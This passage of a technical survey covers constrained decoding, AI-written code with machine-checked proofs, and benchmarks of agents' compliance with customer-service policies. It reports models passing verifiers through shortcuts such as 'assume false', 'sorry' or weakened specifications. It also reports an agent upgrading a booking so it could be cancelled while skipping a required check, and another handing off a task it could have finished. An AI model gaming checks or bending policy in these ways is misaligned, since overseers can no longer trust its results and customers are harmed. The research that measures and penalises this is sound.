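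The weights depend on the total probability of the permitted tokens. A decoder that masks the full vocabulary can simply add it up. One that samples a token first and checks only that token, as the type constrainer of Mündler and colleagues does, never learns the total. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, estimate it from the rejections. Their sampler draws tokens, removing each invalid one, until it finds a valid token to use. It then keeps drawing until it finds a valid token a second time. If ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and *n* is the number rejected overall, the estimate is

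$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}.$$

Suppose one invalid token has a probability of 99% and one valid token has 1%. The estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases and either 0.5 or 1 in the rest, averaging exactly 0.01. A single estimate can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only needs the average to be right. The number of checks depends mainly on invalid tokens that are about as probable as all the valid ones combined, so the method runs faster with models that already tend to follow the constraint.

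### Paying the cost in advance

More recent methods do most of the extra computation before generation begins. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small predictor of *c*, called SHIM, for each grammar. They have the language model generate 1,000 outputs without constraints and label each as valid or invalid. The predictor uses the parser's state, the partly written symbol and the candidate token. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the prediction. The mask still blocks invalid tokens, so a poor prediction can only distort the probabilities of the permitted ones.

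They measured the remaining distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Masking has a divergence of about 1.8 in the `A` and `B` example. The bias was much milder on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, where masking averaged 0.16. The simpler of their two full predictors averaged 0.04, and ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar because it takes so much computation, averaged 0.35. An output took 3.0 seconds with masking, 2.5 with the predictor and 16.6 with ASAp. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output. The predictor suits a grammar that many requests share, but it would be awkward for an agent whose tools change between requests, because each new grammar needs its own training samples.

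*GrammarRL* (September 2026) describes how to change the language model itself, using reinforcement learning that needs no example answers. A frozen copy of the model scores each output by how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training improved constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points without slowing generation. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo that generated ten times as much text.

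Restoring the model's own probabilities helps only if the model gives correct answers a high probability. On one of Park and colleagues' programming problems, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 outputs were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely output; masking produced 363 correct outputs and ASAp produced 69. Overall, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on problems about binary numbers, but 73% less often on problems about text.

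### Answers with no room for working

Masking can also make an answer worse by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. A language model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token. It can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single pass, however long the question is.

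*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves a limit on what a model can compute when it has a fixed number of layers and may give only answers from a finite set. A threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce whatever such a model outputs. This circuit is a network of gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. It can get wider for longer inputs, but not deeper. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits cannot determine whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one given point to another.

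The limit disappears when the model can write out its working before it answers. For any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), some language model can simulate *t* steps of the machine by writing *t* tokens. Banerjee and colleagues proved that this remains true under constrained decoding if the grammar allows this working. Their negative result does not cover formats with infinitely many valid outputs, such as programming languages, where a model might put its working in comments.

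CRANE, the decoding method they built on this result, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as `<<`. The constrainer then enforces the answer's grammar until the closing marker, after which the model writes freely again. They tested CRANE on math word problems in which letters replace the numbers, so the answer is a formula. The table shows the share of correct formulas for four of their nine models.

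| Model | Unconstrained, no working | Constrained throughout | Unconstrained, with working | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The first two columns suggest that the mask itself did little to reduce accuracy, and that the loss came mainly from skipping the reasoning. On eight of the nine models, constrained answers were at least as accurate as unconstrained answers given without reasoning. On a second task, translating arguments into formal logic, the grammar allowed reasoning in comments. Constrained output did better than unconstrained output with reasoning for all three models tested, and CRANE did better than both.

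CRANE's output is longer than purely constrained output. Qwen2.5-Math wrote an average of 159 tokens per problem with CRANE and almost as many without constraints, compared with 27 when constrained throughout. CRANE's guarantee is also narrower, since it covers only the text between the markers. With QwQ 32B, 88% of CRANE's answers were valid formulas, compared with 91% when the constraint applied throughout. An application therefore has to treat a missing or unfinished answer as a failure. XGrammar-2's TagDispatch works similarly for tool calls.

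### When the constrainer rejects valid programs

A constrainer can also be wrong about what is valid. Mündler and colleagues' type constrainer covers only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some programs that compile. In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues measured the effect of this incompleteness. They ran the six models from the original study on HumanEval, with and without type constraints, ten times at each of three levels of sampling randomness. They also ran the weakest and strongest models on MBPP. In total, the models generated about 104,000 programs. The study counted a program as a failure if it was unfinished after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

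Unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The table shows the HumanEval results at the lowest randomness setting.

| Model | Passed tests: unconstrained | Passed tests: type constraints | Compiled: unconstrained | Compiled: type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
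| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

For four of the six models, type constraints reduced the share of programs that compiled, because the guarantee applies only to programs the model finishes. Between 3.5% and 7.6% of the constrained programs in these runs hit the time or token limit, while almost none of the unconstrained ones did. The constrainer also crashed on some of Qwen's programs.

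One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote a function that calls `isPalindrome` and defined `isPalindrome` further down. TypeScript allows this forward reference, but the constrainer does not support it. Under the constraint, the model could still write `is`, because other functions start with those letters, but it could not continue with `Palindrome`. It instead wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to loop until it reached a limit.

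Biagiola and colleagues call this incompleteness bias. The constrainer would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. Overall, constrained programs were less probable under the model than unconstrained ones, especially when they were unfinished. The difference disappeared on problems that the model solved both with and without constraints.

The sampling corrections described earlier could solve only part of this problem. They might make the model less likely to write `is` when the constrainer has ruled out the likely continuation. But they are meant to approximate the model's distribution over programs that the constrainer accepts, and it rejects the solution with `isPalindrome`.

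### Changing the model or the constrainer

One remedy is to train the model to write programs that the constrainer accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if a program passed the constrainer's type check and 0 otherwise, whether or not the program solved the problem. They trained on problems where fewer than 10% of a model's solutions had passed this check. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the share of correct programs rose from 72.3% to 77.6% with constraints and barely changed without them, from 82.3% to 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the constrained and unconstrained results on HumanEval became almost equal, but only because the unconstrained programs got worse.

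The other remedy is to make the constrainer complete. Biagiola and colleagues ran a controlled test on TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a complete grammar. Three models wrote documents for 100 specifications, ten times each. The researchers then removed features from the grammar one at a time. The table shows the share of documents that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Unconstrained | Complete grammar | No space before "=" | No optional spaces at all |
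|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% | 15.7% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most and made no difference to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding the space before an equals sign made the largest model run out of time or tokens in 97% of cases, even though the space has no effect on what a document can express. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested keys had almost no effect. The damage seems to depend on how often the model would have used the forbidden feature, so a designer cannot judge it from the feature's importance in the language.

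### Why the original study found gains

Both studies of type constraints used the same constrainer and the same six models, but Mündler and colleagues used the constrainer only to replace programs that had failed to compile, so it could not lower the score. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, 17 of 636 programs had failed to compile, so the score could rise by at most 2.7 percentage points. It rose by 2.2.

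Biagiola and colleagues applied the constrainer to every program, including the 98% of Qwen's programs that would have compiled without it. On 40 of the 159 problems, fewer than one in ten of Qwen's solutions passed the constrainer's check, so the constrainer could have made many good programs worse.

The original design also gave each failed program a second attempt, which the unconstrained baseline did not get, so some of the gain may come from trying again. The study's repair experiment gives an idea of how much, because there the unconstrained models also got a second attempt, along with the compiler's error message. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B repaired about 90% as many programs without type constraints as with them, so retrying without constraints probably achieves most of the gain for a strong model. Gemma 2 2B repaired only a little over half as many without them, so the constraints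 mattered much more for that model.

For a language with an ordinary compiler, a developer can generate code without constraints, compile it, and turn on constrained decoding only if compilation fails. If the system releases only programs that compile, the guarantee is as strong as it would be with constraints on every token.

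## How can generated code be proved to meet its specification?

A model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every valid input, and a verifier can check the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", which generates code from an informal description. The verifier checks the proof from scratch, so it doesn't matter how the model found it.

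A verified program consists of the specification, the executable code, and proof annotations. The annotations state intermediate facts that the verifier needs in order to prove that the code meets the specification, and they don't affect what the program does.

### A loop proved by hand

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method, adapted from an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) in *AxDafny*, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

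```dafny
method AddUpTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;  // move to the next number
    s := s + i;  // add it to the total
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The verifier can't run the loop for every possible *n*, so it checks an arbitrary pass instead. This needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and after every pass. The two `invariant` lines together form this condition.

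Dafny turns the method into verification conditions, which are logical formulas that together imply that the method meets its specification. Here there are four:

1. **Entry.** The invariant holds before the first pass, when *i* and *s* are both 0: $n \ge 0 \Rightarrow \big(0 \le 0 \le n \ \wedge\ 0 = 0 \cdot 1/2\big)$.
2. **Preservation.** If the invariant holds and the loop continues, the invariant still holds after *i* becomes *i* + 1 and *s* becomes *s* + *i* + 1: $\big(0 \le i \le n \ \wedge\ s = i(i+1)/2 \ \wedge\ i < n\big) \Rightarrow \big(0 \le i+1 \le n \ \wedge\ s+i+1 = (i+1)(i+2)/2\big)$.
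3. **Exit.** If the invariant holds and the loop stops, the postcondition holds: $\big(0 \le i \le n \ \wedge\ s = i(i+1)/2 \ \wedge\ i \ge n\big) \Rightarrow s = n(n+1)/2$.
4. **Termination.** The quantity *n* − *i* is positive whenever the loop continues, and every pass reduces it by 1.

The entry and termination conditions follow immediately. For preservation, *i* < *n* implies *i* + 1 ≤ *n*, and halving both sides of (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2) = *i*(*i* + 1) + 2(*i* + 1) gives the new value of *s*. At the exit, *i* ≤ *n* and *i* ≥ *n* imply *i* = *n*, so the invariant becomes the postcondition. An SMT solver checks all four conditions automatically.

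Suppose the model had written `0 <= i` in place of `0 <= i <= n`. Entry and preservation still hold, but the exit condition fails for *n* = 3, *i* = 5 and *s* = 15. These values satisfy its left-hand side, but the postcondition requires *s* to be 6. Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition, with the line number, and can sometimes print a counterexample like this one. The program is still correct, and no run with *n* = 3 reaches *i* = 5. After a loop, the verifier can use only the invariant and the stopping condition, so it must consider every state that they allow.

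A real bug can produce a similar message. Swapping the two lines in the loop body makes each pass add the old *i* instead of the new one, so preservation fails. A counterexample is *n* = 1, *i* = 0 and *s* = 0, where one pass leaves *s* at 0 but the invariant requires 1. This counterexample does occur in a real run. A failed verification therefore shows that either the code or the annotations need fixing, and the model has to find out which.

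### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. It also sends verification conditions to an SMT solver. Integers in executable Rust code have a fixed size, while Dafny's `int` has no limit. With 32-bit unsigned integers, the sum above overflows once *n* exceeds 92,681. A Verus version therefore needs a precondition that bounds *n*, and the model must also prove that no intermediate sum overflows.

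Lean is a proof assistant in which the specification becomes a theorem and the model writes the proof explicitly. The model usually writes it with tactics, commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning, such as induction or simplification. A small program called the kernel then checks the resulting proof. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dafny's guarantee depends on an SMT solver, a large program with a history of bugs, whereas Lean's depends on its much smaller kernel. However, a solver spares the model many routine steps.

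Rust programs can also be verified in Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rust-Prover, which translates Rust into Lean functions. Loops become recursive functions, and each arithmetic operation returns either a value or a failure, so a proof must show that overflow cannot happen. One program in the paper reverses the digits of a number by moving the last digit of `cur` onto the end of `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 used the invariant that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer, here 321. It wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in around two minutes.

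| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program language | Dafny, which compiles to Python, Java and others | Rust | Lean, or a translation into Lean |
| What the model adds to the code | Invariants, assertions and lemmas | The same, plus bounds on machine integers | An explicit proof |
| What checks the result | An SMT solver | An SMT solver | The kernel |
| Typical errors of Gemini 3 Flash in AlgoVeri | Failed verification conditions, once early syntax errors are gone | Persistent syntax and type errors | Lemmas that do not exist, or real ones misapplied |

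### Generate, verify, repair

Models rarely get a long proof right on the first attempt, so most systems run a loop:

1. The model receives the specification and writes the code and proof annotations.
2. A script checks that the specification is unchanged and that the proof contains no forbidden shortcuts.
3. The verifier runs. If it accepts the file, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

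The second step is necessary because verifiers have commands that accept a claim without proof. In Dafny, `assume false` makes every later statement provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. These commands are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a finished program that relies on one has no guarantee of meeting its specification.

Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, rejects such commands and any deletion or change of the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses. A second language model checks for subtler cheating, such as a rewritten definition that makes a condition trivially true. The main model has 20 attempts, and between them the system keeps the full text of the last attempt and a summary of lessons from earlier ones. On 250 competition problems that Breen and colleagues translated into Dafny, AxDafny produced verified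 programs for 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for one attempt by GPT-5.5.

Some of that gain could come simply from having more attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, by comparing independent attempts with chains of up to 15 repairs, using the same number of generations for each. Repair did no better than independent attempts, and long chains often did worse. Gemini 3 Flash made better use of the error messages, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds. But they ran this comparison only on GPT-OSS-120B, so they did not show that repair beats independent attempts for Gemini.

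### From 2025 to late 2026

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in September 2025 from sources such as programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. They kept 10,868 after quality checks and tested nine models, usually with five attempts per task. At least one model succeeded on 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the main Lean tasks. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Adding an informal description to the specification made no significant difference.

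These figures do not isolate the effect of the language, because the three sets contained different tasks and specifications of unequal difficulty. AlgoVeri removes this problem by stating the same 77 specifications in all three languages. They cover textbook algorithms whose correctness depends on a whole data structure, such as insertion into a balanced tree. The table shows the share of tasks with a verified program that another model classified as using the requested algorithm.

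| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 rounds | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 13.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten chains of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Dafny was the easiest language for every model, even with identical specifications. The check on the algorithm also matters. The verifier alone accepted 55.8% of Gemini's Dafny programs, but the check rejected some of these for using a simpler algorithm than the task required and others for using shortcuts such as a contradictory assumption.

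By October 2026, systems built on newer models had solved most of these benchmarks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested EasyProver, which runs Claude Fable 5 as a tree of agents. A parent agent gives lemmas or alternative strategies to child agents, which each have their own context and return only their findings. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. A task counts as resolved if the system proves the theorem or proves that it is false, since benchmarks contain some false statements.

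| Benchmark | Contents | Earlier result | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 Dafny programs without their annotations | 68% verified (2024), 89% (2025) | 92.7% (AxDafny) |
| VERINA | 189 Lean tasks | 4.9% proved on one attempt (2025) | All resolved (EasyProver) |
| CLEVER | 161 Lean tasks based on a Python benchmark | 54% proved (2026) | 113 of 143 usable tasks resolved (EasyProver) |
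| AlgoVeri, Lean version | 77 classical algorithms | 14.3% at most (February 2026) | All resolved (EasyProver) |
| VeriContest | About 1,000 competition problems in Rust | 13.8% proved on one attempt (May 2026) | All proved (Rust-Prover) |

The columns measure different tasks. EasyProver received a fixed program and theorem and wrote only the proof, whereas AlgoVeri's original test also required the code. *P³* (2026) notes that VERINA and CLEVER were designed to cover writing the specification as well. Ganguly and colleagues did not run Claude Fable 5 without their agent system, so it is unclear how much the system adds to the model.

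*VeriContest* (2026) most clearly separates the stages of producing verified code. In single attempts, the strongest model tested wrote correct code from an informal description for 97.5% of problems, but proved only 13.8% of given programs correct. It produced the specification, code and proof together for 6.8% of problems.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the proof task in Lean, with up to 40 official checks per theorem. Three agents working in parallel proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems in about 35 hours. On the original Verus task, which they tried on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. So both a better model and repeated checking contributed to the improvement. The model might have seen the Verus reference proofs, which had been public since May, but no Lean proofs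 of these theorems existed.

Cheaper models could prove many of the same theorems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, leaving 179 for Opus. That cut the recorded cost from $1,792 to $643. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of the theorems it tried in a ten-theorem sample.

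Ganguly and colleagues built a harder benchmark, AEGIS, from programs that a model wrote in Rust and a tool translated into Lean. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about these programs. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts that state what a function must do. A model also wrote the statements, so some of the unresolved ones may be false.

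### Training with the verifier as the reward

A repair loop leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but verification can also serve as a reward in training. Reinforcement learning often generates several attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every attempt fails, then none scores above the average and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt was a single lemma short of a proof.

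Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit instead. They sort what a program must prove into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of the functions it calls, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Let *N<sub>c</sub>* be the number of obligations in category *c*, and *e<sub>c</sub>* the number that the verifier reports as failed. The partial score is

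$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\ N_c - e_c)}{N_c},$$

where the sums cover only categories that the task contains. For code generation, the weight *w<sub>c</sub>* is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. Each *N<sub>c</sub>* is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding an easy obligation such as `invariant true`.

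Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and an attempt fails one of each. The partial score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.58. Bonuses and penalties then make honest partial work better than cheating:

| Submission | Final score |
|---|---|
| Full verification | 3 |
| One postcondition and one safety check fail | 0.58 |
| Verification after weakening a postcondition | At most 0 |
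| No submission | −1.5 |
| An obligation assumed instead of proved | At most −2 |

They first trained a copy of the model solely to restore missing annotations, then froze it. While the main model learned to write code and proofs, the frozen copy rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the main model received the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten versions. Their largest model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. The table shows its success on DafnyBench programs held out from training.

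| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the model had to add only annotations, but a large difference when it also had to write the code. This fits the explanation that a pass-or-fail reward loses information when every attempt in a group fails. Without the specialist, the rate for code and annotations was 88.7%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the held-out programs, so all the results for trained models are somewhat inflated. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, reached 97.6% on the same task.

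The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Verus problems, although its training had included no Rust. In a separate experiment, the model had to fix real software issues and verify a formal model of each fix. Further training raised the share of held-out issues it resolved, as judged by hidden tests, from 59.6% to 72.5%.

### What proofs catch that tests miss

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with tests. It adds formal specifications to 500 real issues from Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off the top of some histograms because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires that the bounding box contain every point and that each of its sides touch one. It therefore rejects any box that is too small or too large, even for lists of points that no test contains.

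Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a formal specification, as judged by hidden tests. But about a quarter of the patches that passed every test violated the specification on some inputs. When the model was given the correct specification and had to verify its patch against it, it resolved 95.1%. Some of this gain may come from the information in the specifications, since the agents that wrote them could see the correct patch and the tests. When Opus wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one.

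Ma, Mikek and colleagues verify only a model of the changed code, written in a language that the verifier supports, and use axioms to describe the existing functions it calls. They checked the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, and compared their reference models with the repository code on at least 100,000 inputs each. The evidence that the verified model matches the Python patch is therefore testing and review, not proof.

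A proof also doesn't cover properties missing from the specification, such as speed. Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed and 43 ran out of time or memory. Of 52 solutions to medium problems, only 6 passed, and again none of the failures was a wrong answer. Slow, simple algorithms are often easier to verify, and Dafny's translation to Python adds delays, so verified code still needs performance tests. Verified programs can also give wrong answers when a model writes both the code and the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.5% and 14.8% of verified programs failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

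Proofs for short programs have become fairly quick and inexpensive. In Serbanuta and colleagues' main run, the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. The slowest proof took 70 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67. For the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, the Verus proofs took a median of two attempts and 6.1 minutes, at a median cost of $0.92. These figures don't include writing the code or a correct specification.

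### Whole repositories

Competition problems usually involve one function, while real software has many functions that depend on one another. Agents can already prove individual results in large verified projects. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved every targeted lemma from existing developments in Coq, another proof assistant. EasyProver resolved 597 of 600 verification conditions in NTP4VC, an industrial benchmark.

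Writing a whole repository along with its proofs is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects built from existing repositories, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. Agents had 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting met 87.3% of the specifications but completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. These results date from August 2026, before the models that solved VeriContest.

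The unfinished projects were rarely close to completion. Nine of GPT-5.5's 16 had more than ten specifications left to prove, often because those specifications all depended on the same missing invariants. In the other agents' runs, specifications that needed no supporting lemmas passed 83.9% of the time, while those that needed a chain of four or more passed 50.6% of the time. In the completed projects, supporting lemmas typically made up about three-quarters of the proof text, and nearly every project used some of them for several specifications.

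Agents wrote far more proof than code. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of implementation and 1,077 lines of proof per project. In a few cases, agents replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify, and then proved all its specifications. But most settled on an implementation early, and when a proof stalled, they kept working on it instead of rewriting the code to make it easier to prove.

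## How is an agent's compliance with a policy measured?

Researchers measure an agent's compliance by running it on test tasks and examining what it did, because verifiers can prove properties of programs but not yet of a language model in conversation.

### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench, the source of the two retail rules, set the pattern for these tests. Its simulated customer follows instructions that the agent cannot see, for example to ask for a refund to a different card. To score the final database, a program compares it with the one that a correct solution would leave.

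The original benchmark had 165 retail and airline tasks. τ²-bench added a telecom domain, where the customer also has tools, such as the settings on their own phone, and the agent has to talk them through using these. Sankar and colleagues ran 278 of its tasks:

| Domain | Tasks | Agent's tools | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 16 | A return is possible only for a delivered order. |
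| Airline | 50 | 14 | A customer can add checked bags to a booking but not remove them. |
| Telecom | 114 | 13 | The agent may request payment only for an overdue bill. |

Comparing databases takes few resources, is repeatable, and allows for the many ways an agent can reach the right result. But a database doesn't record lookups or the order in which the agent made its calls.

In an airline task described by He and colleagues, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4 mini looked both up, upgraded one to business class so that it qualified for cancellation, and cancelled both. It never called the tool that checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. He and colleagues count both the missing check and the upgrade as violations, but the run received full credit on τ²-bench. The check only reads data, so skipping it did not affect the database. The upgrade did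 change the database, and since the run still received full credit, the benchmark's own solution apparently includes the upgrade. Its designers may have read the policy differently.

### Completing tasks and obeying rules

To separate the two, He and colleagues report two numbers alongside conformance: raw utility, the share of tasks that the agent completed, and conforming success, the share that it completed without breaking a formalised rule. Without any enforcement, GPT-5.4 mini's 50 airline tasks divided as follows:

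| | No rule broken | A rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Task not completed | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Raw utility was therefore 48%, conformance 64% and conforming success 34%. Almost half of the conforming runs did not complete the customer's task. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 made 11 lookups, found everything it needed for an exchange, and then transferred the customer to a human.

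A single attempt is also weak evidence of reliability. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent with an overall success rate of 80% has a pass^5 of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, if it solves every task 80% of the time, but 80% if it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

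Suppose researchers run each of *N* tasks *n* times, and the agent succeeds *c<sub>i</sub>* times on task *i*. The usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The pass^*k* estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 6 of the 56 possible groups of five qualify, or 11%. Raising 6/8 to the fifth power would give 24%, but this method overestimates the true value on average.

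Even pass^5 is a weak test of a hard constraint. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that task, at 95% confidence.

### Grading the trace

Other benchmarks check the steps an agent took as well as the result. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a later version is called SOPBench) has 663 tasks built around services such as bank transfers and driving tests. Each service has conditions; to schedule a driving test, for instance, the user must be at least 16 and have passed a knowledge test. The task generator varies which conditions hold, so the agent should sometimes perform the service and sometimes refuse.

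The agent reads the conditions in its prompt, and the benchmark also has them as code. An agent passes a task only if it meets three requirements:

- It never called a service whose conditions were unmet.
- The final database matches the one that the coded version produces.
- It made every required verification call before the service.

Because of the last requirement, an agent that books the driving test without checking the user's age fails, even if the user is 40. In 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and most other models that supported tool calls passed between 30% and 50%. Scores fell further when the simulated user tried to talk the agent out of following a rule.

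People had to design AgentOrca's tools and conditions by hand. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automated most of this work. Their system starts from a manual and a list of tools:

1. A program splits the manual into passages, and a language model identifies which passages refer to one another. The program then samples a group of passages, favouring parts of the manual that few tasks cover. Larger or more scattered groups tend to give harder tasks.
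2. The model writes a request that falls under these passages and fixes the facts of the case, such as whether an item is in stock.
3. The model writes checks on the trace. A check can require a call with particular arguments, forbid one, or require one call to come before another.
4. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages. For each tool, this states when the manual permits a call and what the call changes.
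5. The SMT solver Z3 searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.
6. A language model decides which of the two is wrong and repairs it. After five rounds, any remaining conflicts go to a human reviewer.

Suppose the task is to supply a monitor that is in stock, and the checks require calls to `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` in either order. The world model permits `assign_warehouse_picker` only after `check_inventory`. Z3 finds a trace that passes both checks but violates the world model because it assigns the picker first, and the repair adds a check on the order. A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check, Z3 looks for a trace that the check rejects but the world model and all the other checks accept.

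To avoid irrelevant conflicts, the search for weak checks considers only the conditions on tools that the checks mention, so it would miss a forbidden call to any other tool. The solver would also miss a misreading that appears in both the checks and the world model, since GPT-5.4 wrote both. Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed and found no such case, although they removed 12 tasks for other faults, such as requiring exact wording in an argument.

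MANTRA contains 285 tasks in six domains, kept from 703 that were generated. Three domains use the τ²-bench policies. The others use a synthetic manual for business operations, a cabin-safety compendium of more than 16,000 words, and a guide to the doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. In runs with six models, 76% of the failed checks involved a required call that the agent omitted or made with the wrong arguments. The checks cover the steps that complete the task, so a pass corresponds to conforming success, meaning that the agent completed the task and followed the policy.

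### Recent scores without enforcement

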